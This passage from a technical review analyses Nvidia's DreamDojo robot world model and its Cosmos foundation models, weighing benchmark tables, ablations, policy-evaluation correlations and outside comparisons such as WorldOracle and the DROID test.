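| Human video | Hours | In-lab Eval | EgoDex Eval | DreamDojo-HV Eval | Counterfactual Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.576 | 19.952 | 18.274 | 20.472 |
| In-lab | 55 | 20.913 | 20.267 | 18.621 | 20.755 |
| In-lab and EgoDex | 884 | 20.972 | 20.334 | 18.706 | 20.797 |
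| All three | 44,711 | 21.016 | 20.414 | 18.724 | 20.852 |

PSNR rises at every step in every column, and Gao and colleagues conclude that more diverse data keeps helping. But about 70 to 75% of the total gain comes from the first 55 hours, all recorded at one laboratory table. Going from 884 to 44,711 hours adds only 0.02 to 0.08 dB. The smallest of these increases is on DreamDojo-HV Eval, the test modeled on the large collection, where SSIM and LPIPS also got slightly worse when that collection was added to the mixture.

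The test may understate what the large collection can do, because 50,000 steps is a short run. Gao and colleagues sampled evenly from the three collections, so if they used the same batch size as in the full pretraining, the model saw about one clip for every nine seconds of DreamDojo-HV. Still, the pattern suggests that much of the benefit comes from learning how a first-person view changes as hands move, which takes relatively little video, and less comes from the variety of objects and places.

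The final models had 140,000 steps of pretraining and a mixture weighted towards DreamDojo-HV. Each cell gives PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS:

| Test | Cosmos-Predict2.5, no human video | DreamDojo-2B | DreamDojo-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-lab Eval | 20.576 / 0.774 / 0.222 | 21.114 / 0.774 / 0.222 | 21.413 / 0.788 / 0.208 |
| EgoDex Eval | 19.952 / 0.787 / 0.219 | 20.411 / 0.775 / 0.226 | 20.525 / 0.787 / 0.213 |
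| DreamDojo-HV Eval | 18.274 / 0.754 / 0.236 | 18.813 / 0.747 / 0.238 | 18.924 / 0.751 / 0.228 |
| Counterfactual Eval | 20.472 / 0.802 / 0.190 | 20.907 / 0.787 / 0.192 | 21.087 / 0.793 / 0.185 |

DreamDojo-2B beats the baseline on PSNR in all four tests, by about half a decibel. On SSIM and LPIPS it matches the baseline on In-lab Eval and does slightly worse on the other three. This may be because its video is blurrier. A sharp mug in the wrong place lowers PSNR because the pixels are wrong both there and where the mug should be, while a smudge between the two places lowers it less. The larger model has a better LPIPS than the baseline in all four tests, but a better SSIM only on In-lab Eval.

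It is also unclear whether this comparison is fair. The baseline had 25,000 steps of post-training, while the default for the final models is 50,000, and the paper doesn't give the number of steps used for these scores.

The ablation study, which tests the model's components one at a time, suggests that this matters. Gao and colleagues took Cosmos-Predict2.5, trained it for 30,000 steps on GR-1 recordings alone, and added their three design changes in turn:

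| Version | Ordinary GR-1 recordings, PSNR | Counterfactual Eval, PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 16.199 | 19.448 |
| Relative actions | 16.522 | 19.482 |
| Plus actions attached to their own frames | 17.626 | 20.783 |
| Plus loss for the change between frames | 17.630 | 20.980 |

Attaching each group of actions to its own frames adds 1.1 and 1.3 dB, far more than any amount of human video adds in the other tests. The additional loss term makes almost no difference on ordinary recordings but adds 0.2 dB on the unusual movements.

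The model in the last row was trained without human video, yet on Counterfactual Eval it has a PSNR of 20.980, an SSIM of 0.796 and an LPIPS of 0.189. It beats DreamDojo-2B on all three measures, and its PSNR is half a decibel higher than that of the baseline that had 5,000 fewer steps. If both experiments used the same test videos and robot data, a little more post-training improved results on this test more than 44,711 hours of human video did. The runs may have differed in other ways that the paper doesn't mention. Gao and colleagues also plot PSNR during post-training, and the model with latent actions peaks higher than the one without human video, most clearly on EgoDex Eval.

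The better evidence for using human video comes from people's judgements. Gao and colleagues had an AI image editor replace the backgrounds in 50 test scenes with settings like those in the human videos. Twelve volunteers then watched pairs of generated videos in random order, next to the real recording. They chose which video had more believable physics (for instance, whether objects kept their shape and moved only when touched) and which showed the robot following its commands more closely. All models had 30,000 steps of post-training.

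| Preferred model | Compared with | Physics | Following commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo-2B | Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 62.50% | 63.45% |
| DreamDojo-14B | Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 73.50% | 72.55% |
| DreamDojo-14B | DreamDojo-2B | 72.50% | 65.53% |

The 73.5% figure is higher, but probably largely because of model size. The paper doesn't give the baseline's size, and the volunteers preferred the 14B model over the 2B model almost as often as over the baseline, even though both DreamDojo models were trained on the same human video. If the baseline was the 2B version of Cosmos-Predict2.5, 62.5% is the fairer estimate of what the human video adds. That is a moderate preference, and with only 50 scenes it could easily shift by several points.

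### The cost of speed

Gao and colleagues tested the distilled model against its teacher by having each generate one-minute videos of GR-1 at work. On one H100 chip, the teacher produced 2.72 frames per second and the distilled model 10.81. Gao and colleagues report a higher speed for the distilled model, 10.93 frames per second, in the abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

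The student's PSNR was 13.146, against 14.086 for the teacher, and its LPIPS was 0.485 against 0.412. Gao and colleagues call this a minor degradation. The drop in PSNR corresponds to a squared error about 24% higher, and is roughly twice DreamDojo-2B's gain over its baseline, although that gain was measured on different videos. Both models score low because small deviations add up over a minute. For example, a gripper that arrives slightly late counts as wrong in every frame until it catches up.

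The researchers also distilled a model trained without human video and compared the two students. The student whose training included human video had higher PSNR in all four tests, but its lead was smaller than its teacher's. On Counterfactual Eval, the lead shrank from 0.44 to 0.11 dB, and SSIM and LPIPS were slightly worse than without human video. Distillation therefore preserves the benefit best for familiar kinds of movement. This matters because a person steering a virtual robot, or a program comparing possible movements, will produce many unfamiliar ones.

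### Judging a policy without the robot

The most practically useful result concerns policy evaluation. Gao and colleagues trained a version of GR00T N1.5, one of Nvidia's robot policies, to pack fruit into a bag with an AgiBot robot, and post-trained DreamDojo-2B on the same recordings. They saved copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at different points in its training and tested each one on 20 arrangements of fruit, first on the real robot and then inside DreamDojo, for about 80 seconds per arrangement. People counted the fruit in the bag, and five pieces was the top score. The policy had to work from a single camera and without joint positions, since DreamDojo generates only one view and no joint data.

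Across the checkpoints, the real and the simulated success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.995. This measure is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The second measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), checks whether the simulator ranks the policies correctly:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|s_i-s_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(s_i<s_j)\neq(\hat s_i<\hat s_j)\big]$$

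Here $s_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, $\hat s_i$ is its simulated success rate, and the bracket is 1 when the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Misordering two policies with very different real success rates raises the value more than misordering two that are nearly equal. A simulated tie can also count as a violation, as *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports of a similar test. DreamDojo's value was 0.003, so any checkpoints it misordered were nearly equal in quality.

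Neither measure shows whether the simulated success rates are accurate. Suppose three checkpoints succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in reality, but 45%, 60% and 75% of the time in the simulator. The correlation is a perfect 1 and the MMRV is 0, yet every estimate is 15 to 25 percentage points too high. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that DreamDojo's success rates are often higher than the real ones, which they attribute to its difficulty in generating "nuanced failures". If the relation is as linear as the correlation suggests, a developer could use a few real trials to correct the estimates, but only for the robot and task tested.

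The experiment shows that DreamDojo can track one policy's progress on one task, which is useful to a developer who has 30 checkpoints and one robot. It doesn't show that DreamDojo can choose between two different policies. Checkpoints of one policy share a design and training data, and they probably range from hopeless to competent, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Two rival policies might both pack 60% of the fruit, but one fails by dropping fruit and the other by missing the bag. A simulator that underestimated drops would wrongly rank the first policy higher. The paper doesn't give the number of checkpoints. If success rose steadily with training, sorting the checkpoints by training time would have ranked them just as well.

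The result is also little evidence of whether training on human video helped, because the test used the same task as the robot recordings, and Gao and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with a model trained without the human video.

Results for other simulators vary more when the tests include several tasks or policies. *DreamFAR* (2026) compares an early and a late checkpoint of one policy on three household tasks, with 32 episodes for each pairing of checkpoint and task. It reports a correlation of 0.71 for its own world model, which also overestimated success rates. *DREAM* (2026) uses a simulated reconstruction of the real scene and reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, one of them fruit packing, across three different policy designs. Its simulator mostly underestimated success rates, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

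*DreamTrue* (2026) shows most clearly where the overestimates come from. In its test of four policies on three simulated tasks, the baseline world model overstated success most for the weakest policies, because it showed failed grasps as successful. The baseline's success rates were off by 12.92 percentage points on average, compared with 7.08 for DreamTrue's own model. Developers most need an accurate simulator for weak policies, since testing those on a real robot risks breaking something.

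### Planning and live control

A robot can also use a world model to look ahead before it moves. In the planning experiment, five checkpoints of the fruit-packing policy each proposed a movement, and the distilled DreamDojo-2B generated a video of each one. A separate value model used the videos to estimate how many steps remained in the current subtask. The robot carried out the movement with the lowest estimate.

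Gao and colleagues tried this in 10 scenes with two groups of checkpoints. In the group whose checkpoints differed more, planning raised the success rate by 17% over the best single checkpoint. They don't say whether the 17% is in percentage points or a relative increase. The gain was smaller in the other group, which contained mostly fully trained checkpoints. In both groups, planning nearly doubled the success rate compared with picking proposals at random.

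The comparison with the best checkpoint is the more demanding one, because a developer without DreamDojo would use that checkpoint. Picking at random sometimes selects weaker checkpoints, and may cause further problems by switching between incompatible plans halfway through a grasp. Ten scenes is also a very small sample. But unlike the replays, this experiment tested a real robot packing fruit, and the robot did better even though looking ahead made it slower to react.

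*DreamAvoid* (2026) also uses the distilled DreamDojo to choose among a policy's candidate movements. DreamDojo's videos may be blurred or contain errors that real video does not, so *DreamAvoid* trains its value model more heavily on difficult cases, and 40% of the training examples come from failures and borderline attempts.

Gao and colleagues demonstrated live teleoperation by running DreamDojo-2B on a desktop computer with an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card from Nvidia, and connecting a PICO virtual-reality controller. An operator could move the arms of a virtual G1 humanoid in real time. They report no measurements of the demonstration, such as the delay between command and picture or the share of tasks completed. They do say that the model is weak on uncommon actions such as slapping and fast waving, which an operator can easily produce.

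The DreamDojo paper also doesn't test whether recordings made by virtual teleoperation can train a robot, which is the obvious reason to want them. Recordings made in other models have worked as training data. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnWorld-Latent*, had operators steer virtual robots inside a world model from Alibaba and added the recordings to a policy's real training data. The policy then wiped a plate successfully in 32 of 35 attempts, up from 27. In *DreamFAR*, a policy trained on real and simulated recordings of putting bags of chips into a basket did nearly twice as well as one trained on the real recordings alone.

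### Longer tasks and other robots

Gao and colleagues' replays mostly last five seconds, and the successful policy evaluation covers one task. Tests published in October and November 2026 go further, and DreamDojo performs much worse in them.

In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had world models replay episodes, each about two minutes long, of a robot picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening drawers. About 40% of the robot's attempts fail, so a model that always predicts success will often be wrong. The overall score, from 0 to 100, averages three things: whether objects end up in the right state, whether the robot and objects are in the right places along the way, and how closely the picture matches the original around the hands and objects. The team first used the same data to adapt each model to the AgiBot G2 robot or to a pair of YAM arms. In one further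 test, a policy controlled the G2 instead of a human operator.

| Model | G2, first 30 seconds | G2, full episode | G2, policy's movements | YAM, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.86 | 63.33 | 64.69 | 51.19 |
| IRASim | 49.20 | 35.04 | 48.70 | 40.82 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.59 | 30.40 | 34.44 | 26.24 |
| DreamDojo-2B | 50.56 | 27.08 | 44.63 | 31.99 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 53.99 | 26.60 | 42.80 | 37.83 |

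DreamDojo ranks in the middle of the tested models for the first 30 seconds, then loses almost half its score. Its score for the placement of robot and objects falls most, from 53.96 to 18.10. At ten frames per second, a two-minute episode takes about a hundred blocks of 12 frames, and each block starts from only the last generated frame. GE-Sim 2.0 uses four earlier frames and also receives the gripper's planned path drawn onto the image. Duan and colleagues think the drawn path may explain GE-Sim 2.0's lead, though they warn that the models differ in too many ways to be sure.

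DreamDojo compares less well with IRASim. IRASim has 0.7 billion parameters, about a third as many as DreamDojo-2B, and started from a version trained on robot recordings, but it holds up better over full episodes. It also does better on the policy's movements, the condition closest to policy evaluation, where it gets the state of the objects right 62% of the time, compared with 44% for DreamDojo.

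*WorldOracle* is not fully independent. Several of its authors work at Nvidia, including Shenyuan Gao, DreamDojo's co-first author, so a careless setup of DreamDojo is unlikely. Two other authors, Liliang Chen and Nan Wang, worked on GE-Sim 2.0, the winner.

A team with no Nvidia authors got a worse result for DreamDojo. Liao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation*, adapted DreamDojo-2B and Cosmos-Predict2.5 to the Franka robot arm in the DROID dataset, using the same 3,000 clips for both. On 293 new episodes, DreamDojo had a lower PSNR (19.74) than Cosmos-Predict2.5 (20.65). Its generated arm also overlapped less with the outline of the real one, scoring 0.304 to Cosmos-Predict2.5's 0.398, where 1 is a perfect match.

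In 133 of these episodes, the real robot lifts an object. An AI judge shown a few frames from each video detected a lift in 68% of the real videos, 31% of Cosmos-Predict2.5's and 8% of DreamDojo's. When the researchers changed the commands so that the gripper never closed, DreamDojo's figure was 10%. Objects in DreamDojo's videos mostly stayed on the table whether or not the commands closed the gripper.

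But this adaptation was very brief. DreamDojo's default post-training runs through 26 million clips, about 800 times as many as the 32,000 that Liao and colleagues used. They also tested the official GR-1 version, which had the full post-training, and its outlines overlapped by 0.815. Their own model, which receives a computer-drawn image of the robot's arms in the right position for every frame, reached 0.861 and a slightly higher PSNR, while DreamDojo was ahead on LPIPS. So DreamDojo can follow commands well on a robot it has trained on at length, but the DROID test calls into question the hope that pretraining on human video helps it adapt quickly to a new one.

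The public leaderboard of *WorldArena* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, shows a similar result. Liao and colleagues list its scores for simulated two-armed robots as of 7 November 2026. Among the seven earlier models on their list that take robot actions as input, DreamDojo ranks last for image quality, realism of contact with objects, and accuracy of the robot's path. It scores 0.151 for path accuracy, compared with 0.275 for the action-driven version of Cosmos-Predict2.5 and 0.586 for GE-Sim 2.0.

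Even on DreamDojo's own test sets, a newer model now does better. Zhao and colleagues report these scores for GR-1, with PSNR first and LPIPS second:

| Model | In-lab Eval | EgoDex Eval | DreamDojo-HV Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo-14B | 21.41 / 0.21 | 20.53 / 0.21 | 18.92 / 0.23 |
| RynnWorld-Latent | 21.42 / 0.20 | 20.89 / 0.19 | 19.22 / 0.21 |

The lead is negligible on In-lab Eval and about 0.3 dB on the other two. Zhao and colleagues used DreamDojo's published scores instead of running it themselves, and their model builds on Cosmos3-Edge, a newer Nvidia video model, which may account for some of the difference. They pretrained it on about 6,190 hours of video, a seventh of DreamDojo's total. Only a fifth of that video shows people, and the rest comes from real and simulated robots. With a newer starting model and more varied training data, 1,219 hours of human video were enough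 to match or beat DreamDojo's results from 44,711 hours.

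## Cosmos, the video models under DreamDojo

RynnWorld-Latent and DreamDojo both started from video models in Nvidia's Cosmos family, so their tests partly measured Cosmos. Since January 2025, Nvidia has developed the family from models that only generate video into a single network that also answers questions and both takes in and produces robot actions. The latest versions can do much of what DreamDojo does.

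### From the first Cosmos models to Cosmos-Predict2.5

Robot actions were optional in the first Cosmos models, now called Cosmos-Predict1. In *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), Nvidia fine-tuned versions with 5 and 7 billion parameters on the Bridge dataset to predict the next frame from a robot arm's movements. Both beat IRASim, the small model that later outscored DreamDojo over full episodes in the *WorldOracle* test.

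For Cosmos-Predict2.5, the model DreamDojo starts from, Nvidia collected 35 million hours of raw video from the internet and private collections, up from 20 million for the first models. It cut the video into more than 6 billion clips of 5 to 60 seconds. Filters removed near-duplicates and clips with distorted pictures or a lot of on-screen text, as well as cartoons and video games, whose physics is often wrong. According to *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI*, about 4% of the clips passed, compared with 30% for Cosmos-Predict1.

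That left about 200 million clips. Even if each lasted only five seconds, they would total about 278,000 hours, six times as much as DreamDojo's human video. Some show people moving about and handling objects, and Nvidia added recordings of several robots, including AgiBot's. The baseline "without human video" in DreamDojo's tests had therefore already trained on a lot of video of people, though not on DreamDojo's first-person recordings. This may be one reason why adding those recordings improved DreamDojo's scores so little.

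The model generates 93 frames at a time, or 5.8 seconds at 16 frames per second. It can start from text alone or from text with a picture or short video. A separate Nvidia model, Cosmos-Reason1, turns the text into numbers that the video network can use. After general training, Nvidia fine-tuned separate copies on five kinds of video, including driving, robot manipulation and scenes in which objects disappear from view and come back. It then merged these copies into one model by averaging their parameters. Nvidia later improved the 2-billion-parameter version by reinforcement learning, with another AI model scoring eight attempts at each video.

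Nvidia compared the result with Wan, Alibaba's family of open video models, on PAI-Bench, a benchmark for video of the physical world. These are the overall scores, where higher is better:

| Model | From text | From a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B | 0.768 | 0.810 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5-14B | 0.768 | 0.810 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 0.764 | 0.804 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 0.761 | 0.797 |
| Wan2.2-27B-A14B | 0.769 | 0.806 |

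The models score nearly the same on the benchmark, which shows no difference between the two sizes of Cosmos, but people did see one. In Nvidia's comparisons with Wan2.1-14B, they preferred the small Cosmos model 33.0% of the time and Wan 34.8%. They preferred the large Cosmos model 48.6% of the time and Wan 31.8%. DreamDojo's volunteers also favoured the larger model, so automatic scores probably understate how much the larger size helps.

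Nvidia also made its own action-driven version before DreamDojo. It trained the 2B model on the Bridge dataset, where each action is seven numbers for the gripper's movement, rotation and width. On 100 test episodes the model reached a PSNR of 24.95, compared with 21.14 for the action-driven Cosmos-Predict1. That version added the actions to the signal for the noise level, as DreamDojo later did. The researchers also tried supplying them as a separate input for the network to look up, which gave 24.41, and stacking them onto the picture data, which gave 23.11.

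This version already had one of DreamDojo's main weaknesses, because it started each new block of video from only the last generated frame.

### Changing how a scene looks

Cosmos-Transfer2.5 is a companion model that changes how an existing scene looks. It takes a video's outlines, depth or segmentation (a map of which pixels belong to which object) and generates a realistic video with the same layout and movement. The original video can come from a camera or a physics engine.

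Nvidia tested whether such videos help a real robot. Researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of a two-armed robot putting a grey apple into a grey bowl. Cosmos-Transfer2.5 then made five versions of each recording with different colours, tables, lighting and backgrounds, while the recorded actions stayed the same. The researchers tested three policies, giving each one three attempts in each of ten settings. The policy trained on the original recordings succeeded once in 30 attempts. Ordinary image edits, such as changes in brightness and blur, raised that to 5, and the Cosmos videos raised it to 24.

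Some settings, such as those with a differently coloured bowl, resembled the generated videos. But the policy also succeeded in all three attempts with extra objects on the table and all three with the kitchen drawers open, which the generated videos did not cover. The original policy succeeded only once in three attempts even in the familiar setting, so a better one would have left less room for improvement. Still, these results are stronger evidence than a video score because they measure a real robot's performance.

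### How Cosmos 3 joins reasoning and generation

A robot clearing a dinner table might need one model to find the dishes and plan the work, another to choose movements, and a world model to predict the results. *Cosmos 3* (2026), Nvidia's technical report on the next generation, argues that separate models waste computation and that understanding a scene and predicting it require much of the same knowledge. Nvidia's fact sheet *LLM Info* dates the release to 31 May 2026. GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Cosmos 3 open world foundation model for physical AI* reported that Nvidia announced the models at GTC Taipei together with the Cosmos Coalition, a group of companies working on world models.

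Cosmos 3 handles every task as one sequence of tokens in two parts. The first part holds text and any pictures the model has to interpret. The second holds the video, pictures, sound and actions that the model generates or that the user supplies as a starting point. Every layer of the network has one set of parameters for the first part, which Nvidia calls the reasoner, and another for the second, which it calls the generator.

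The reasoner produces text one token at a time, like other language models. The generator starts from noise and removes it step by step, as Cosmos-Predict2.5 does, but it can do this for video, sound and actions together.

The two sides meet in an operation called attention, which lets each token draw on information from others. The network computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query $Q$, a key $K$ and a value $V$. It compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens, and the closer the match, the more of that token's value it passes on. With AR (autoregressive) for the reasoner's tokens and DM (diffusion model) for the generator's, the two outputs are

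$$O_{AR} = \text{Attn}_{causal}(Q_{AR}, K_{AR}, V_{AR})$$

$$O_{DM} = \text{Attn}_{full}\big(Q_{DM}, [K_{AR}; K_{DM}], [V_{AR}; V_{DM}]\big)$$

The first line allows a text token to draw only on earlier tokens in its own part. The second allows a video token to draw on all the text and everything else in the generator's part. Suppose the prompt is an instruction for a robot to lift a mug by the handle. While removing noise from the gripper's pixels, the generator can use the reasoner's representation of the word "handle", the picture of the mug, and the frames before and after.

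Information flows only from the reasoner to the generator. This preserves the language abilities the reasoner started with, but the reasoner can't detect a mistake while the video is being generated. To have it check whether the mug spilled, a user has to feed the finished video back in. The name "reasoner" can mislead, because for an ordinary video the reasoner only processes the prompt and doesn't write out a plan first.

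Video, sound and actions arrive at different rates, so the network also needs a common clock. Cosmos 3 gives each token a position in time, and the step from one token to the next is

$$\delta t = \frac{\text{TPS}_{base}}{\text{TPS}}$$

where TPS is the number of tokens per second in that stream and $\text{TPS}_{base}$ is 6. Video at 24 frames per second has 6 compressed frames per second, so each takes a step of 1. Actions recorded 24 times per second take steps of 0.25, and four of them cover the same time as one compressed frame. This serves the same purpose as DreamDojo's grouping of actions in fours, the change that improved its predictions most.

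### Actions in Cosmos 3

DreamDojo describes human actions with 32 numbers that have no fixed meaning, and robot actions with joint positions. Cosmos 3 describes both in terms of movement through space. If $T_{t-1}$ and $T_t$ are the position and orientation of a hand at two moments, the action is

$$\Delta T_t = T_{t-1}^{-1}\,T_t$$

which is the movement as measured from where the hand was before. As with DreamDojo's relative actions, the starting point drops out.

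Three numbers give the change in position and six give the change in orientation. A robot arm with a gripper needs these nine numbers and a tenth for how far the gripper is open. A person filmed by a camera on their head needs 57: nine for the head, nine for each wrist, and three for the position of each of the ten fingertips. Each kind of body has its own small input layer, which converts its list of numbers to a common length, and its own output layer, which converts them back. All kinds of bodies share the rest of the network.

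A human wrist and a robot's wrist therefore have the same description from the start, whereas DreamDojo's latent action model had to learn such similarities. But someone has to measure or estimate where the head and hands are in each human video. Gao and colleagues chose latent actions largely to avoid this, although recorded hand movements performed slightly better in their tests.

The same network can use actions in three ways, depending on which tokens start as noise:

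| Mode | Given | Generated | Similar to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward dynamics | Starting frames and actions | Video | DreamDojo |
| Inverse dynamics | Video | Actions | DreamDojo's latent action encoder |
| Policy | Starting frames and an instruction | Video and actions | A world action model |

When used for forward dynamics, Cosmos 3 is a world model in the strict sense, without the changes that Gao and colleagues made to Cosmos-Predict2.5. It can also generate pictures, video with stereo sound, and text. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), the model card for the 16-billion-parameter version, lists a maximum of 400 frames per video and a default of 189, or almost eight seconds at 24 frames per second. The card's example for the AgiBot robot predicts 16 frames at a time and starts each block from a single picture. The version released in May therefore had no better memory than DreamDojo when used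 this way.

### Sizes and training data

Cosmos 3 comes in three sizes. Because each layer has two sets of parameters, each model has about twice as many as the language model design behind it:

| Version | Parameters | Design behind it | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 4 billion | 2 billion, trained by Nvidia from scratch | On the robot or other device |
| Nano | 16 billion | Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B | Workstations |
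| Super | 64 billion | Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 32B | Data centres |

For Nano and Super, Nvidia started both the reasoner and the generator from Qwen's trained parameters. The component that compresses video comes from Alibaba's Wan2.2. Nvidia's leading open model for robots is therefore built partly from a Chinese company's open models.

Nvidia trained the generator on 767 million images, 348 million videos, 139 million sound samples and 8 million action samples. Actions made up about 0.6% of the samples. The model card lists 340 million samples as "YouTube Video" and 7 million from a private dataset called "Egocentric". It gives no source for the egocentric samples, so it's unclear whether they include DreamDojo-HV's 1.135 million recordings.

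### What Nvidia measured

Nvidia's report compares Nano and Super with other models in ten areas. Asterisks mark versions that Nvidia had trained further for the task:

| Area | Nano | Super | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| General visual reasoning | 69.6 | 73.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 77.5 |
| Reasoning about robotics | 55.1 | 57.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 58.2 |
| Reasoning about smart infrastructure | 61.0 | 62.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 58.6 |
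| Reasoning about driving | 76.0 | 79.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 47.2 |
| Text to image | 84.61 | 91.36* | Gemini 3 Pro Image: 90.85 |
| Text to video | 79.4 | 80.0 | Veo 3.1: 79.1 |
| Image to video | 82.7 | 82.8 | Veo 3.1: 82.6 |
| Sound | 7.34 | 7.31 | Veo 3.1: 7.45 |
| Robot video from actions | 25.5* | 26.0* | Ctrl-World: 23.0 |
| Robot policy | 39.7* | not given | π0.5: 28.1 |

The reasoner is best compared with the Qwen models that Nvidia started from. Super scores only 0.9 points more than Qwen3-VL-32B on general reasoning, but 5.2 more on robotics and 38.6 more on driving. Nvidia's training therefore added specialised knowledge and barely changed general ability. The driving score is so far above Gemini's that it probably also partly reflects training on similar questions, since Nvidia fine-tuned the reasoner on driving data.

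Cosmos's video scores are within about a point of those of Veo 3.1, Google's closed model. Without error margins, that gap is too small to establish a lead, but matching Veo with open weights is still an achievement.

The best image score and both robot scores come from separately trained versions, so Nvidia's claim to have put everything into one model also needs qualification. The versions share a design, which leaves a developer less software to maintain, but a robot that needs the best planner, simulator and policy may still need three sets of weights.

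### What others found

Some of the rankings come from outside tests. In June, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, ranked further-trained versions of Cosmos 3 first among open models for making images from text and video from images, according to the technical report. RoboArena, which compares policies on real robots, ranked Cosmos3-Nano-Policy-DROID first that month. NVIDIA has also reported first places on the Physics-IQ, R-Bench and PAI-Bench leaderboards for generated video.

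In September 2026, Black Forest Labs released *FLUX 3 Action*, a competing 7-billion-parameter world action model. It set a record success rate on RoboLab-120, a leaderboard for robot policies on Nvidia's website, with less than half as many parameters as the best earlier open model.

Unlike these rankings, *WorldOracle* tests how well Cosmos 3 predicts the results of a robot's actions, although some of its authors work at Nvidia. In Nvidia's own report, Cosmos 3 beats Ctrl-World at this task. In *WorldOracle*, Cosmos 3 Nano also beat Ctrl-World in three of the four conditions, but lost to it over full episodes with the AgiBot G2. IRASim beat Nano in three conditions, with less than a twentieth as many parameters. Training on a robot's recordings evidently isn't enough to turn a strong general video model into a reliable robot simulator, at least over two minutes.

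The older Cosmos-Predict2.5 has done fairly well in outside tests. It did better than DreamDojo in the comparison by Liao and colleagues and for path accuracy on the *WorldArena* leaderboard.

### Cosmos 3 Edge

Nvidia left Edge out of the first release and launched it on 16 July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia launches Cosmos 3 Edge model and expands its physical AI push*, 2026). Size is the main obstacle to running Cosmos on a robot's onboard computer, which has limited memory. At two bytes per parameter, the format Nvidia tested for Nano, the parameters take up about 128 gigabytes for Super, 32 for Nano and 8 for Edge, before counting the memory for the video itself.

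Edge has 28 layers, compared with 36 in Nano and 64 in Super, and its layers are much narrower. Its language model largely follows the design of the small Qwen3-1.7B, but Nvidia trained it from scratch instead of starting from Qwen's parameters. The results overview in Nvidia's June report has no scores for Edge.

The best evidence of Edge's quality is RynnWorld-Latent, which Zhao and colleagues built on Edge and which matched or beat DreamDojo-14B on DreamDojo's own tests. But they trained it further on thousands of hours of video, so the result shows that Edge is a good starting point for a world model and gives little evidence of how well Edge works on a robot as released.

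### The interactive models

Like DreamDojo before distillation, the ordinary Cosmos 3 needs every action of a clip in advance, so it can't serve as a live simulator. Joshi (2026), in *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*, announced versions without this limitation on 5 November. Some of the people behind them had worked on DreamDojo. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes three example models, all based on Nano:

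- **Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Bimanual** predicts video from camera movements and the actions of a two-armed robot.
- **Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Transfer** turns the output of a physics engine into realistic video as it arrives.
- **Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Auto** generates matching views from a car's cameras, along with readings from its laser scanner.

Sim-Bimanual does the same job as DreamDojo. It generates video in chunks of one or more compressed frames, each worth four ordinary frames:

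$$p_\theta(z_{1:L}\mid \mathcal{I}_{1:J}) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} p_\theta\big(z_{\mathcal{B}_j}\mid z_{\mathcal{B}_{<j}},\, \mathcal{I}_j\big)$$

Here $z_{1:L}$ is the whole compressed video, $z_{\mathcal{B}_j}$ is chunk $j$, $z_{\mathcal{B}_{<j}}$ is everything generated before it, and $\mathcal{I}_j$ contains the actions and other inputs for that chunk. The probability of the video is the product of the probabilities of its chunks, and no chunk depends on a later one. An operator can therefore change course while the video is being generated, though a controller movement made halfway through a chunk takes effect in the next one.

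The action tokens sit beside the video tokens of their own chunk and stay free of noise. O'Shei (2026) writes in a developer's blog post, *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*, that each action consists of 59 joint values. Nvidia's paper instead describes such actions as relative movements of the camera and the robot's hands, as in the rest of Cosmos 3.

Nvidia converts Nano into a live simulator in four stages. It first trains the ordinary model on the new kind of data and on longer clips. Next, it blocks the model's access to later chunks and trains it to predict each chunk from the real ones before it. The third stage cuts the number of denoising steps, and the fourth trains the model on its own output.

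The third stage trains the model to arrive at the same clean video wherever it starts on the path from noise to video. As in ordinary flow matching, its estimate of the clean value is the mixture minus the share of noise times the predicted velocity. In the earlier example, the mixture is 0.2 and half noise, so a student that predicts a velocity of −1.2 arrives at 0.8. The teacher now moves the mixture a little way towards the clean video, to 0.32 at 40% noise. From there the student predicts −1.1 and arrives at 0.32 + 0.44 = 0.76. The two estimates differ by 0.04, which gives a squared loss of 0.0016, and training pulls the first estimate towards the second, which was made from a less noisy mixture. Once the estimates agree all along the path, the model can take a few large steps instead of many small ones.

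The last stage is Self Forcing, which DreamDojo also uses, and it makes the same kind of comparison between the student's videos and the teacher's. O'Shei says the final model takes four steps, as DreamDojo's does. Nano's standard video settings use 35 steps, each with two passes through the generator, so the distilled model needs 4 passes instead of 70.

Nvidia describes the framework as real-time. Nano's generator has about 8 billion parameters, four times as many as DreamDojo-2B, so each step would normally take four times as much computation. But Cosmos 3 compresses pictures more strongly, so it needs a quarter as many tokens for a picture of the same size. By this rough count, the two models use about the same computation per step.

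### Whether Cosmos replaces DreamDojo

The designs overlap in some places and differ in others:

| | DreamDojo | Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Bimanual |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Cosmos-Predict2.5 | Cosmos 3 Nano |
| Actions in human video | Latent actions | Movements of head, wrists and fingertips, in Cosmos 3's own training |
| Robot actions | Relative joint positions | Relative movements of camera and hands |
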